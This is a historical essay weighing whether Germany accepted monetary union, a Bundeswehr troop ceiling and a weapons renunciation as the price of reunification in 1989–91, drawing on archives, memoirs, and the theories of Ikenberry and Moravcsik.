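Kohl committed himself to monetary union in June. On the eve of the Hanover summit, he told parliament that a united Europe should include one, with a central bank and a European currency, according to de Jonge, in *Helmut Kohl and the founding of the Euro*. At the summit, which Kohl hosted, the Community's heads of government recalled that the member states had already confirmed monetary union as an objective (European Council, 1988). They asked a committee to propose "concrete stages leading towards this union", but did not ask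 it whether to pursue union. They invited the heads of the twelve central banks to serve in a personal capacity, together with three outside experts and a second member of the Commission, under the chairmanship of Delors, rather than adopting Genscher's small panel of independent experts. Pöhl thus became a member, and he signed the committee's report.

That report, of April 1989, proposed the three stages and the independent central bank that the Maastricht Treaty later adopted, along with binding limits on budget deficits. The committee ruled out instructions to the bank from governments, so Sauga and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the plan left the bank's independence open. It also recommended that governments treat a decision to begin the first stage as a decision to carry out all three. At Madrid in June 1989, the heads of government agreed to begin the first stage on 1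 July 1990 and to hold a conference on the later stages some time after that. They set no date for the conference, which is why Kohl and Mitterrand could quarrel about one all autumn. The political scientist Tilo Schabert, in VoegelinView's *The German Question is a European Question*, mistakenly gives 1 July 1990 as the date Madrid set for it.

| Question | Position just before the Wall opened |
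|---|---|
| Aim of monetary union | Agreed, and reaffirmed at Hanover |
| Independent central bank | Recommended by the Delors committee, not yet in any treaty |
| First stage | Agreed at Madrid, to begin on 1 July 1990 |
| Conference to change the treaties | Agreed at Madrid, without a date |
| Date of the common currency | None |
| Second conference, on political union | Proposed by Kohl, not agreed |

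Kohl had told Mitterrand before Madrid that he wanted the conference to begin only in 1991, but would never say so publicly. When the two men dined in Paris on 24 October 1989, Kohl avoided the subject until Mitterrand pressed him, and then became furious, according to Elisabeth Guigou, Mitterrand's adviser on Europe. The next morning Kohl refused to discuss the date. But two days later Dumas, by then France's foreign minister, told Genscher that Kohl had eventually agreed to a conference in the autumn of 1990. If Dumas was right, Kohl gave way two weeks before the Wall opened, for reasons unrelated to reunification. That is hard to reconcile with Kohl's letter to Mitterrand in late November, which again declined the French timetable. Kohl gave his definite consent only on 6 December.

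Even so, Kohl and Mitterrand differed little on timing. Kohl wanted a conference in 1991, and it opened in the last weeks of 1990. His concession at Strasbourg was to commit himself publicly a year in advance, when he would have preferred to say nothing to German voters about the mark. Those who believe Germany accepted monetary union in exchange for reunification can answer that a conference without a date might have been postponed repeatedly. Several officials around Kohl would have welcomed the delay.

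### What Kohl and Genscher wanted

West Germany's founders wrote European integration into their constitution. The preamble of the Basic Law of 1949 included the aim of serving world peace "as an equal partner in a united Europe", and Article 24 let parliament transfer sovereign powers to international institutions. Adenauer, the first chancellor, placed coal and steel under a common authority with France in 1951 and took the country into NATO in 1955. In March 1952 Stalin proposed a united Germany with its own army but outside any alliance. Adenauer continued with Western integration, and historians still argue about whether the offer was sincere. Adenauer's policy was also partly self-interested, because integration was the quickest way for an occupied country to regain some say in its own affairs.

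Kohl thought of himself as Adenauer's heir. According to de Jonge, he shared Adenauer's beliefs that Germany needed a European framework and that Germans had to make up for the wars they had started. As chairman of the Christian Democrats (CDU), he urged the party's 1976 conference to support the political and economic unification of Europe, including a monetary union, and the delegates applauded. De Jonge writes as an advocate and puts the opening of the Wall in the wrong month, but he takes the speech from the conference minutes. He also reports, against his own case, that the party's 1978 programme drew heavily on Kohl's European ideas but left out the common currency, so the party's reluctance about monetary union also dated from the 1970s.

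Genscher liked to say that he wanted a European Germany, not a German Europe. He took the phrase from the novelist Thomas Mann, who had used it with students in Hamburg in 1953. In practice, it meant that Germany should make its important decisions in institutions where its neighbours had votes.

*Kohl confesses to euro's undemocratic beginnings* (Pop, 2013) reports that Kohl, in a 2002 interview with the journalist Jens Peter Paul, argued that "nations with a common currency never went to war against each other". This is doubtful, since the Yugoslav republics still shared the dinar when they began fighting in 1991, but it shows that Kohl saw the currency as a way to prevent war. He also admitted that he would have lost a referendum on the euro and had acted "like a dictator" to introduce it. The Irish Times' *Kohl says German entry to the euro depended on his political survival* adds that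 he stayed on as chancellor until his defeat in 1998 because he doubted that anyone else had the authority to guarantee German entry, and that he sensed strong resistance in his own party.

These admissions complicate the claim that Germany chose monetary union. Kohl and a small group around him chose it, most voters would have rejected it, and Kohl was unsure that another chancellor would see it through. The admissions also point to a motive missing from the view that Germany accepted monetary union in exchange for reunification. A leader who trusts himself but not his successors has his own reason to make a commitment irreversible, whatever France may want. This would explain why Kohl accepted a final date at Maastricht, after the Four Powers' rights had ended.

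Some of Kohl's private remarks at the time also support this view. On 3 December 1989, five days before Strasbourg, he complained to Bush about Thatcher and said that she "should try to bind the Germans into the EC". Bush had been the leader friendliest to unification, and Kohl had little reason to flatter him on this point. Later that month, Kohl told Baker that he had agreed to the conference against German interests because Germany needed friends.

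But in two matters Kohl did not act like a leader who put reassurance first. The first was the border with Poland. He could have reassured others simply by stating publicly that it was final. Mitterrand urged him to do so from 3 November 1989 onwards and warned him that he was "arousing all suspicions". Kohl would agree in private but not say so in public. He argued that only the parliament of a united Germany could bind the country, which was a respectable legal position, but he also faced an election and did not want to offend Germans whose families had fled or been driven from the lost territories. At a dinner on 15 February 1990 Mitterrand told him that the border needed an international act. The French record has Kohl answering "Yes, all right", but the German record has no such reply.

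The other, smaller case was the Schengen agreement on ending passport checks at shared borders, which France, West Germany and the Benelux countries were due to sign in December 1989. The West German government called off the signing at short notice because the text did not take enough account of East Germany. Mitterrand later discovered that nobody had discussed the matter with the East German prime minister, and he took this as a sign that the Germans were putting their own unity ahead of Europe's.

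### Germany's wish to stay in NATO

Offering neutrality was the obvious way for Germany to win Soviet consent most easily. On 1 February 1990 Hans Modrow, East Germany's prime minister, proposed that both German states become neutral on the way to unity. Kohl rejected the idea, and Genscher had said on 31 January, in a speech at Tutzing in Bavaria, that he did not want a neutral united Germany. Genscher was ready to promise that NATO would not expand eastwards, but not to leave the alliance. Both men thus defended a membership that placed German forces under allied command, and they did so against the Soviet Union, which had an army on German soil.

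Other Western governments wanted the same thing, and the United States made it a condition. On 4 December 1989 Bush announced that unification should go together with a "continued commitment to NATO" and an increasingly integrated European Community. Kohl could not have chosen neutrality without losing American support, his most important backing. NATO also protected Germany, so staying in it was not much of a sacrifice. Still, the episode shows that Kohl and Genscher did not regard ties to the West as a burden to shed at the first opportunity. In April 1990 Mitterrand predicted to Bush that even the Soviet leaders would come to prefer having Germany inside NATO to seeing it "exercising its own military sovereignty".

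### What Mitterrand was trying to do

Bitterlich bases his denial of any deal on his own part in the talks. He also claims that monetary union would have come without reunification, which the decisions at Hanover and Madrid make plausible. His statement that Mitterrand stopped opposing reunification after Latché gives less support to the reassurance reading, because it implies that Mitterrand had opposed it before. Several historians now doubt that Mitterrand ever did.

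Schabert bases his case on the papers of the French presidency. In them, Mitterrand tells Helmut Schmidt, Kohl's predecessor, in October 1981 that reunification was "inscribed in history" and that the Soviet empire would weaken enough to permit it within fifteen years. Schmidt thought it would take much longer. In May 1989 Mitterrand told Bush that he was not against it. On 18 October 1989, three weeks before the Wall opened, Védrine wrote that France could not oppose the movement towards German unity and should "accompany" it, taking care that it did not move faster than European integration. Mitterrand used the same word in cabinet in December and January. He liked to say that unity was a matter for the Germans, but that its consequences concerned everyone. On this view, his talk of 1913 was a warning about what might happen if Germany rushed ahead, not an announcement of a coalition he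 meant to lead.

Much of the evidence that Mitterrand was hostile comes from *Verbatim*, the published diaries of his aide Jacques Attali. Schabert compared them with the original papers and found that Attali had altered documents and passed off other people's notes as his own. In September 1989, for example, Mitterrand told his cabinet that Austrian membership of the Community might help to create "a powerful German block in the center of Europe". Attali printed the remark and added a sentence of his own saying that this had to be prevented. Bitterlich told Schabert in 1993 that Kohl's office had also compared the diaries with its own minutes and complained.

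The French historian Frédéric Bozo reached much the same conclusion as Schabert in *Mitterrand, the End of the Cold War, and German Unification* (2009). He used the archives of the French foreign ministry as well as the presidency and interviewed about forty former officials. These wider sources matter because Schabert had relied heavily on copies that Mitterrand's staff had kept for themselves, and critics suspected that the staff had kept the flattering ones. Bozo cites French minutes of a meeting in Kiev on 6 December 1989 at which Shevardnadze urged Dumas to take a clear stand on Germany, and Dumas replied that the German people had a right to self-determination. Obstructing unification would also have been unpopular with French voters, 71 per cent of whom thought it desirable in a November 1989 poll.

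Guido Thiemeyer treats the bargain over the mark as a long-repeated explanation and traces the currency plan through German diplomatic documents from 1987 and 1988. These documents are better evidence of the plan's age than of Mitterrand's intentions. Loth, in *German question European solution*, finds that Mitterrand thought it enough to insist on a European framework for reunification, with monetary union at its core.

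These historians have a strong case against the claim that France tried to stop reunification, but a weaker one against the claim that it set a condition for accepting it. A president who expects German unity, and even welcomes it, can still ask for something in return. The best evidence of a French condition is the minutes of Mitterrand's talk with Genscher in November 1989, which the German ambassador wrote, so Attali's inventions don't affect it. The archives suggest, however, that if Kohl had said no, Mitterrand would probably have sulked and made difficulties, and then gone along. It is much less clear that Kohl knew this at the time. In his memoirs he called Mitterrand's role "opaque" at best, though by then he had probably read Attali.

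### Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint

The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a general reason why a state might limit itself just as it grows stronger. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied states that came out of major wars, and out of the Cold War, far more powerful than those around them. If such a state exploits its advantage, others will resist, arm themselves or combine against it, and it will have to use much of its strength to control them. It can instead accept limits on how it uses its power in return for the others accepting its new position. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint, in which the state gives up some gains now for an order it does not constantly have to enforce.

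Ikenberry gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows the logic. Suppose a state loses 10 units of benefit by binding itself and would lose 50 if a hostile coalition formed against it. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of such a coalition is above one in five. The state can choose restraint without any threat from its neighbours, simply by anticipating how they are likely to react.

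A state that promises restraint can later break its promise, so Ikenberry focuses mostly on how states make their promises credible. Democracies have an advantage because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby them. A strong state can also give weaker ones a regular say in its decisions and join institutions that are hard to leave. Monetary union fits this description closely, since it gave France a vote on interest rates that no German government could take away.

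In Ikenberry's account of 1989–90, Germany's neighbours could accept unification because Germany was already embedded in NATO and the European Community, and because Kohl's government offered to tie it in more tightly. Western institutions also made the outcome less frightening for Moscow, because Germany would be under allied supervision rather than acting alone as a great power. The theory explains why Bonn kept proposing more integration than anyone had asked for, which is puzzling if Germany accepted constraints only in exchange for unification. Kohl, for example, wanted a stronger European Parliament, which France did not demand and did not much want.

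The theory fits less well in other respects. Ikenberry wrote mainly about the leading power of each era, which in 1990 was the United States. Washington set its own conditions for German unity, and Baker told Mitterrand that he wanted the Community to serve as "an anchor for Germany". It is therefore hard to separate German self-restraint from an American plan that Bonn welcomed. A deeper difficulty is that a state binding itself to stop others combining against it is responding to their power, even if they have not yet said anything. Mitterrand's warning about 1913 described a danger that, on Ikenberry's theory, a prudent German government would have foreseen anyway. Strategic restraint is a choice, but Kohl would hardly have made it if Germany's neighbours had not mattered.

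### Principle or excuse?

Politicians nearly always describe their concessions as principles, so the memoirs and late interviews of Kohl and Genscher are weak evidence by themselves, as is Bitterlich's denial. Kohl's remarks to Bush and Baker are better evidence because he made them in private and at the time, but by December 1989 he was already under pressure and may have been presenting a concession as a choice.

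The case that Germany chose monetary union has to rest on evidence from before reunification. Kohl called for monetary union in 1976, when he was in opposition and stood to gain nothing from France. As chancellor he endorsed a European currency before the Hanover summit, helped set up a committee solely to plan for one, and accepted its report at the Madrid summit. None of this could have been a concession made in exchange for reunification, which hardly anyone then expected soon. If the German government had only been pretending to support monetary union, it would also have been foolish to let its central bank governor sign a plan that other governments could later hold it to.

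France had been pressing for monetary union since 1984, however, so Germany was already under French pressure before the Wall fell, though not over reunification. In those years Kohl supported the aim but repeatedly put off committing to it for domestic political reasons. His record is good evidence that he would have agreed to a common currency at some point, but much weaker evidence that he would have done so by 1991, with a final date that no later chancellor could veto.

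No comparable record supports the reassurance reading of the troop ceiling. In the earlier East–West talks on troop cuts in central Europe, Bonn had resisted any separate limit on the Bundeswehr. In 1990 it was willing to accept limits that applied to everyone, and it kept seeking them after Gorbachev had secured a figure for German troops. Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons has a much longer history as a free choice, though de Gaulle had named it as one of France's conditions for reunification in the 1960s, before West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

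## The case that they cost Germany little

One view is that Germany accepted the military and monetary constraints because it gave up little that it valued or would have used. Judging the size of the sacrifice requires estimating what Germany would have done without each promise. Even if Shevardnadze and Mitterrand pressed hard and Kohl wanted to reassure them, that would not prove the sacrifice was large.

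### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Renouncing nuclear weapons was the smallest of Germany's concessions. *West German Military Modernization Goals, Resources, and Conventional Arms Control* (Nation 1991), a study for the American army and air force with information up to February 1990, found that Bundeswehr planners assumed a non-nuclear future. German history and growing public opposition to nuclear weapons ruled out anything else. No party in the Bundestag called for a German bomb, and the parties argued about American warheads and NATO's strategy for using them. In a 1989 poll that Nation cites, almost half of West Germans accepted nuclear weapons in the alliance as long as the Soviet Union had them, and 24 per cent wanted none under any conditions.

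Some conservatives had begun to doubt the American nuclear guarantee after the superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles. Similar doubts had helped persuade France to build its own nuclear arsenal, but German plans did not change. The West German government was already working for a worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

Germany did lose the option of building nuclear weapons later, because the Two-plus-Four Treaty has no exit clause. In 1990 hardly anyone in Bonn valued that option, though some of Germany's neighbours were glad Germany had lost it.

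### How large the Bundeswehr would have been

The troop ceiling is harder to judge because Germany had a large army and meant to keep one. But the government had decided to shrink it before Shevardnadze asked for cuts in May 1990. Stoltenberg, the defence minister and former finance minister, announced a review in the spring of 1989, before the Berlin Wall opened. The cabinet approved its result on 6 December, and he explained it to parliament the next day, in a debate printed in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 11/182* (1989).

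| Plan or proposal | Active soldiers |
|---|---|
| West German forces in December 1989 | about 490,000 |
| "Bundeswehr 2000", the earlier plan | 456,000 |
| Cabinet plan for 1995 | 420,000 |
| The same plan after a treaty in Vienna | possibly 400,000 |
| Ceiling for united Germany, July 1990 | 370,000 |
| Proposal by the minister Jürgen Möllemann, December 1989 | 350,000 |

The ceiling was 30,000 soldiers, or 7.5 per cent, below the 400,000 that Stoltenberg thought possible after an arms-control treaty. He considered a treaty very likely, and said the government could then decide whether later talks allowed further cuts.

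Stoltenberg's main reason was a shortage of young men. According to Nation, the number of 19-year-old men would fall by nearly half between 1988 and 1994, which could leave the Bundeswehr up to 100,000 conscripts short. The ministry had planned to fill the gap by lengthening military service from 15 to 18 months, drafting married men and lowering medical standards. In December 1989 the government promised to drop the extension if the Vienna talks succeeded.

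Money was the other reason. In Nation's middle projection without arms control, the defence budget would fall DM 161 billion short of its needs between 1990 and 2005, about 19 per cent of expected spending. A first arms control treaty would roughly halve the gap if spending kept up with inflation. Even the full gap was less than 1 per cent of expected national output, so Germany could have afforded to close it if it had felt threatened. The budget was also not yet under pressure. Stoltenberg's East German counterpart complained in the Volkskammer (1990), East Germany's parliament, that the West German defence budget for 1990 was the highest either German state had ever passed.

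Erwin Horn, the Social Democrat who replied to Stoltenberg, said that domestic pressures would have forced the cuts even if nothing had changed abroad. Horn wanted to deny the minister credit for foresight, but Stoltenberg himself had cited the shortage of recruits and the budget. Their agreement is good evidence that the Bundeswehr would have shrunk to about 420,000 without any Soviet demand, and it might well have gone lower. Möllemann sat in the same cabinet as Stoltenberg, and the chairman of Möllemann's party, Otto Graf Lambsdorff, had warned that the government might have to revise any figure within weeks or months.

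The Soviet threat was also fading, so Germany had less reason to keep a large army. In a poll taken just before the Wall opened, fewer than one in seven West Germans were worried about a Soviet attack. Reese reports in *From Combat Zone to Strategic Hub*, a study of German planning documents, that in May 1990 the armed forces staff expected the Soviet Union to be incapable of a surprise attack on central Europe from the mid-1990s.

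However, Stoltenberg's plan covered only West Germany, and a united Germany would have about a quarter more people. At the same ratio of soldiers to population, his army of 420,000 would grow to about 530,000, and a ceiling of 370,000 would be a 30 per cent cut. That figure overstates what Germany gave up, because Bonn had no plan for so large an army and Nation expected the rebuilding of the East to squeeze defence spending. But 7.5 per cent is probably too low, since unification would also have brought in East German conscripts just as West German ones became scarce.

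Soldiers had not expected a cut to 370,000 troops, according to the *Jahresbericht 1990* (1991), the annual report of the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces. The government also surprised them in July 1990 by shortening military service from 15 to 12 months. The change took effect at the end of September, which caused the Bundeswehr considerable difficulty.

Germany also lost some freedom to enlarge its army later. Stoltenberg had told parliament that he wanted signed treaties before relying on them, and he described the Bundeswehr as insurance against risks that nobody could calculate. A planning paper that Reese dates to August 1990 supports his caution. It estimated that the Soviet Union, after leaving Germany, could rebuild an army capable of attack in one to two years, and that NATO could cope as long as it could enlarge its own forces again. Under the ceiling, Germany could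 still train reservists but could not expand its standing army, a loss that probably mattered more than the 30,000 soldiers.

### Moravcsik's explanation of Maastricht

Monetary union is the hardest case for the view that Germany lost little, since Germany gave up a currency it used every day. The best-known argument for that view comes from the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), he studied five major negotiations, from the Treaty of Rome in 1957 to Maastricht. Most historians had explained European integration by idealism or by the wish to prevent another war. Moravcsik writes in his *Preface to the Chinese Edition of The Choice for Europe* that both explanations treated economic integration as only an incidental means to political ends. He thinks governments wanted integration mainly for its economic benefits.

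In his explanation, governments first form their aims, largely in response to powerful domestic producers such as exporters and farmers. They then bargain with one another, and the government that can most easily do without an agreement gets the best terms. Finally, they hand powers to common institutions so that none of them can easily go back on the deal. In *Review section symposium* (Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues, 1999), Helen Wallace summed up the book's picture of European integration as "calculating statecraft" in the service of British, French and German economic interests.

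On Maastricht, Moravcsik argues that German business strongly supported monetary union and that Kohl's government took its side. France and Italy needed German consent to gain a say over interest rates, while Germany could accept the existing system, so it could refuse any central bank that did not resemble its own. This explains the treaty's terms better than reunification does. If France had obtained monetary union in return for consenting to German unity, one would expect the central bank to be closer to the French model.

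On this view, reunification might have affected the timing of monetary union but did not create Germany's interest in it. Kohl's government would have wanted a union on these terms anyway, so it gave up little by agreeing to one.

### What exporters stood to gain

About half of West Germany's exports went to other members of the European Community, and a rising mark made those exports harder to sell. Guirao (2022) points out in *Deutsche Mark über alles* that after September 1949 the mark was never devalued against the other currencies in the system and rose repeatedly.

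With a common currency, neither France nor Italy could devalue against Germany again, and this protected German exporters. Suppose the exchange rate is three francs to the mark, and a German firm spends DM 95,000 making a machine that it sells in France for DM 100,000, or 300,000 francs. The mark then rises by 3 per cent, as it did in January 1987. The firm can raise its price to 309,000 francs and risk losing the order to a French competitor whose costs have not changed. Or it can keep the old price, which is now worth only about DM 97,100, and lose more than half its profit. The new currency was also likely to be weaker than the mark against the rest of the world's currencies, because it would include countries with a record of higher inflation.

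The European Central Bank was modelled on the Bundesbank, which limited what Germany gave up by accepting monetary union. Savers and firms could still expect a central bank committed to stable prices. Kohl also lost less power than a French president would have, because no chancellor had ever controlled the Bundesbank's interest rates.

The Bundesbank's influence over its neighbours was of limited use to Germany too. Guirao argues that the other governments negotiated the treaty in a hurry mainly to escape German interest rates. The Bundesbank's discount rate, at which it bought short-term bills from banks, rose from 2.5 per cent at the end of 1987 to 8.75 per cent in 1992. In Guirao's view, reunification did not oblige the other governments to form a monetary union, and they did so because of how Germany financed reunification. High rates hurt French borrowers without benefiting Germany,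 so ending the Bundesbank's dominance could help France far more than it hurt Germany, whose real loss was an interest rate set for German conditions alone.

Moravcsik's account is weakest on how much German business wanted monetary union. The German industry federation, the BDI (1996), called it a particularly important contribution to making Germany competitive again. But the federation was writing more than four years after Maastricht, when supporting the union meant supporting government policy. Guirao finds that the Delors report had no broad backing from business or academic economists when Community leaders approved it in June 1989. Many scholars think that Kohl's reasons were mainly political and that business did not drive his decision.

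German exporters, too, already had much of what they wanted. The European Monetary System went more than five years after January 1987 without another general realignment, and exporters had fairly stable exchange rates while Germany kept the mark. Monetary union would protect them against future devaluations. The value of that protection became clear in September 1992, when speculation forced Italy and Britain out of the system, but the governments had already signed the treaty by then.

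In their survey of research on why monetary union happened, Sadeh and Verdun (2011) also doubt explanations based on domestic politics. They regard domestic motives as essentially opportunistic and attribute the union to a Franco-German deal that balanced national interests. This counts against the idea that business pressure was decisive, but it is compatible with Moravcsik's point about bargaining, since a deal between governments can reflect economic interests and each side's strength.

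### The Bundesbank's objections

The Bundesbank thought Germany was giving up something significant. It had opposed even the European Monetary System in the late 1970s. In September 1990, under Pöhl's presidency, it published a statement on the coming negotiations. It argued that a monetary union would tie its members together irrevocably and would need a comprehensive political union to last. It also wanted strict entry conditions instead of fixed dates.

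In July 1990 Kohl's government brought East Germany into the mark faster than the Bundesbank thought wise. In March 1991 Pöhl told a committee of the European Parliament that the result was a disaster and cited it as a warning to Europe. He announced his resignation two months later.

Much of this is consistent with Moravcsik's argument. The Bundesbank was defending its own power, so it had reason to exaggerate the danger. Its hostility also helped German negotiators, who could tell the French that anything weaker than a copy of the Bundesbank would be rejected in Germany. But Germany did not obtain the political union that the Bundesbank considered necessary, and Kohl accepted a fixed date for monetary union. If the Bundesbank was right, Germany gave up a working currency for one that might not last, and a risk that large is a cost even if the new currency survives.

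### Kohl and the voters

German voters were attached to the mark. Kohl discussed their opposition to the euro in a 2002 interview with Jens Peter Paul, who published it in a doctoral thesis. National Review's *The Original Sin*, which quotes Pop's report of the interview, gives Kohl's estimate of the odds in a referendum as about seven to three against the euro. He said East Germans had only just received the mark and would never have voted to give it up. He expected the Social Democrats neither to oppose the euro nor to fight for it. The Irish Times reports that nobody in his own party openly rejected it, but many wanted to postpone it for a few years.

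Kohl's estimate that Germans opposed the euro by seven to three was a guess he made in retirement, and stronger opposition makes him look braver. But research on public opinion also finds that the euro was unpopular. Pappi and Thurner write in *Die deutschen Wähler und der Euro* that when European leaders made the final decision on 2 May 1998, they knew German opinion ranged from sceptical to hostile. Kohl lost the election that autumn and, according to EUobserver's summary of his memoirs, blamed the defeat on the euro.

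Public opposition to the euro is compatible with Moravcsik's argument, because a government can serve business against the wishes of most voters. Exporters have organisations and regular access to ministers, whereas voters had no referendum and no large party that opposed the euro. But the opposition is hard to reconcile with the claim that Germany gave up little it valued. Many Germans saw the mark as proof that their country had recovered from the war, and a well-designed central bank could not replace that.

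Commercial interests also do not easily explain Kohl's behaviour. If industry had been pushing strongly for monetary union, he would have had less reason to think that only he could get it through the CDU, a party close to business. When Paul asked whether he had accepted the euro in return for French support on reunification, Kohl answered that the first message was "No more war" and that reunification was not the main concern. He denied a bargain over unity but did not claim an economic motive.

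### Which commitments were cheap

The low-cost reading explains the weapons renunciation well, as it does NATO membership, which Kohl and Genscher wanted to keep anyway. It explains most of the reduction in the Bundeswehr, but not why Germany turned a flexible plan into an international promise, or why Kohl fought for the last 20,000 soldiers. On monetary union, it explains why Germany got the central bank it wanted, but it is much less convincing on why Kohl agreed to a final date against his own finance ministry's advice and gave up a currency that most voters wanted to keep.

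## Where the three readings part

Supporters of all three readings cite many of the same documents, so another quotation from Kohl or Mitterrand is unlikely to settle the dispute. Facts that would be likely under one reading but surprising under another are more useful.

If Germany accepted the constraints in exchange for unity, its position should have shifted once unity needed other governments' consent, and refusing should have carried a real penalty. Germany should also have conceded no more than others demanded, in a form they chose. If Germany wanted to reassure its neighbours, its policy should already have been moving in that direction before the Wall opened, and it should have volunteered concessions nobody had requested. If Germany gave up little by accepting the constraints, it should have agreed to them quickly and bargained hard only over the details it cared about.

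These signs can be misleading. A government that sincerely wants to reassure its neighbours by accepting constraints may still bargain over them, and one that accepts constraints in exchange for something else may offer them early to get better terms.

### Germany's position before and after the Wall opened

West Germany had renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in stages since 1954, so almost nothing changed in 1990, when it mainly extended the pledge to the enlarged country. Bonn had no earlier position on foreign troops and nuclear weapons in eastern Germany to compare with its 1990 stance, since the question could arise only when Germany was about to unite.

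The troop ceiling was a real change. The government had decided in December 1989 to cut the Bundeswehr to 420,000, but it could have revised that plan at any time. In late January 1990 Bush told Kohl about a new American proposal for the Vienna talks. According to the American record, which Dodis has published, Kohl expected the two governments to agree easily and cared most that Europeans should see Bush "taking the initiative". The proposal, which Bush announced on 31 January, covered American and Soviet troops in central Europe but not German forces. Less than six months later, Kohl accepted an international limit on the Bundeswehr.

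Reunification changed the timetable for monetary union but not the aim. In *Dreierlei Europa* (2014), Geppert dismisses the idea that Germany accepted the euro in exchange for unity as a legend, because Bonn had supported the project before the East German revolution. But he thinks that without the fall of the Wall the currency would certainly not have come so soon, and hardly in its present form. The upheaval in the East put Bonn under time pressure, obliged it to prove its commitment to Europe, and gave French diplomats leverage to obtain a firm timetable.

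Geppert's two judgements are compatible because the timetable was much of the substance of monetary union. The German finance ministry and the Bundesbank wanted the economies to converge before monetary union, while their French counterparts believed that only a common monetary policy would make them converge. Suppose a country's inflation is three points too high and falls by half a point a year. Under the German approach, the country would be ready in six years, and one bad year would delay the union further. With a fixed date, the union would start on time with whichever countries qualified. By accepting a date, Kohl gave up much of his officials' position that convergence should come first.

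Reunification also sped up progress towards a treaty during 1990. Guirao notes that the Community's leaders were still in no great hurry at Strasbourg and were looking ahead to the European Parliament that would sit from 1994. After the East German election in March, they wanted a treaty that every member could ratify before the end of 1992.

### What a refusal would have cost

Refusing the troop ceiling would have been dangerous. On 5 December 1989 Gorbachev complained to Genscher that Kohl's Ten-Point Plan consisted of "ultimatum demands" on East Germany, according to the *Record of Conversation between M. S. Gorbachev and Minister of Foreign Affairs* (1989). His tone softened in 1990, but Shevardnadze had made a lower ceiling a condition for accepting Germany in NATO. If Kohl had rejected any limit, the settlement would probably have stalled with Soviet troops still in the East and the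 Four Powers' rights still in force. But Gorbachev needed German credits, so he might well have accepted a higher ceiling rather than break off the talks. The danger of a refusal therefore better explains why Germany accepted a ceiling than why the ceiling was 370,000.

Moscow had similar leverage over the limits in the East. The Western allies found this out in September 1990, when their objection to the word "deployed" put the signing in doubt.

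Germany would probably have lost the support of all Four Powers, including the United States, if it had refused to renounce nuclear weapons. That risk is not evidence of Germany's motives, however, because nobody important in Bonn was considering a refusal that it could have deterred.

Monetary union is harder to judge because the penalty for refusing shrank as the commitment grew. In December 1989 Kohl risked isolation in Europe when he needed support for unity. By October 1990 Germany was united, and according to Guirao the only tangible progress since the Strasbourg summit was the conditional date for the second stage. More than a year later, Kohl agreed to 1999 as the final date. Refusing then would have damaged his relations with France and his hopes for Europe, but would not have undone reunification.

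### Offers beyond what others asked for

Kohl bargained for a higher troop ceiling than Moscow demanded. Germany's later efforts to extend troop limits to other countries made its own position less unusual without adding to its concessions. Kohl only confirmed what Gorbachev already assumed about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Genscher did make Moscow an early offer. In his Tutzing speech of 31 January 1990, ten days before Gorbachev accepted that the Germans could decide on unity for themselves, he suggested keeping East German territory outside NATO's military structures. The National Security Archive writes that he "opened the bidding" on assurances about NATO. He was bargaining, because he knew that Moscow would have to agree, though the offer can look like reassurance because Moscow had not yet set its terms. In July, Kohl held out for terms less generous to Moscow.

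Kohl also went beyond French demands in European policy. Hans Tietmeyer, then a senior finance ministry official, writes in German History in Documents and Images' *European and German Unification* that Kohl repeated his proposal for a second conference, on institutional reform, at the Strasbourg summit, and that the leaders put it off. Tietmeyer thinks Mitterrand did not want a dispute about political union to burden the monetary talks. According to a later account in Business Standard, the two men agreed in April 1990 to pursue a political union as well.

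Kohl's biographer Hans-Peter Schwarz, whose view Loth discusses in Vierteljahrshefte für Zeitgeschichte, thinks Kohl gave way on the currency to make progress towards political union. If Schwarz is right, the second conference was something Kohl wanted in return. But a stronger European Parliament would have bound Germany too, so a chancellor who wanted to keep his country as free as possible is unlikely to have asked for it.

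### Who chose the form

The two German governments presented the weapons pledge as a reaffirmation of old promises, which suited them. The form of the troop ceiling was a compromise between a German declaration and a treaty limit, and all six governments helped shape the military rules for eastern Germany. At Maastricht, Germany largely designed the central bank, while France and Italy secured the starting date for the single currency.

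Germany's influence over the form of the constraints is only weak evidence that it accepted them freely, because a government can negotiate the details of terms it had no choice but to accept. That influence is better evidence about how much Germany gave up, since a government that writes many of the terms can protect what it values most.

| Commitment | Did Germany's position change? | Likely result of a refusal | Did Germany offer more than others asked? | Who chose the form? | Best fit |
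|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troop ceiling | Yes, from a national plan to a lower figure promised abroad | Soviet troops stay and the settlement stalls | No, Kohl bargained the figure up | Bonn and Moscow | Price |
| Weapons pledge | Hardly | Loss of all Four Powers' support, but Bonn never considered refusing | No, but it agreed without bargaining | Germany | Low cost |
| Limits in the East | No earlier position | Moscow opposes NATO membership | Yes at first, less by July | All six governments | Price, which Genscher anticipated |
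| Monetary union: the aim | No | Quarrels with France | Kohl added political union, perhaps as a demand of his own | Mainly Germany | Reassurance |
| Monetary union: conference in 1990 | Yes | Isolation at a critical moment | No | France | Price |
| Monetary union: start by 1999 | Yes | Damage to European policy, but not to unity | No | France and Italy | Kohl's own wish to make it irreversible |

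The last row is the least certain. Some of Kohl's willingness in 1991 may have come from promises he and Genscher made under pressure in 1989.

### Monetary union without reunification

Suppose East Germany had survived into the 1990s under a reformed communist government. If West Germany would still have given up the mark, reunification cannot have been the main reason it did.

There is a good case that it would have. Besides approving the first stage, the Community's members had decided in June 1988 to let capital move freely from July 1990. Once investors can move money freely across borders, a country that fixes its exchange rate against the mark can no longer set its own interest rates, because money will leave if its rates are too low. France would therefore have had to let the franc float, follow the Bundesbank indefinitely or gain a say in its decisions.

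French discomfort was also growing before the Wall opened. Guirao attributes the hurry towards Maastricht to the way Germany financed reunification. But his figures show that the Bundesbank's Lombard rate, which it charged banks for short loans, nearly doubled between July 1988 and October 1989. Most of the rate's rise to its 1992 peak therefore came before Germany had to pay for reunification. Some of the French pressure that Guirao describes would have existed even if Germany had stayed divided.

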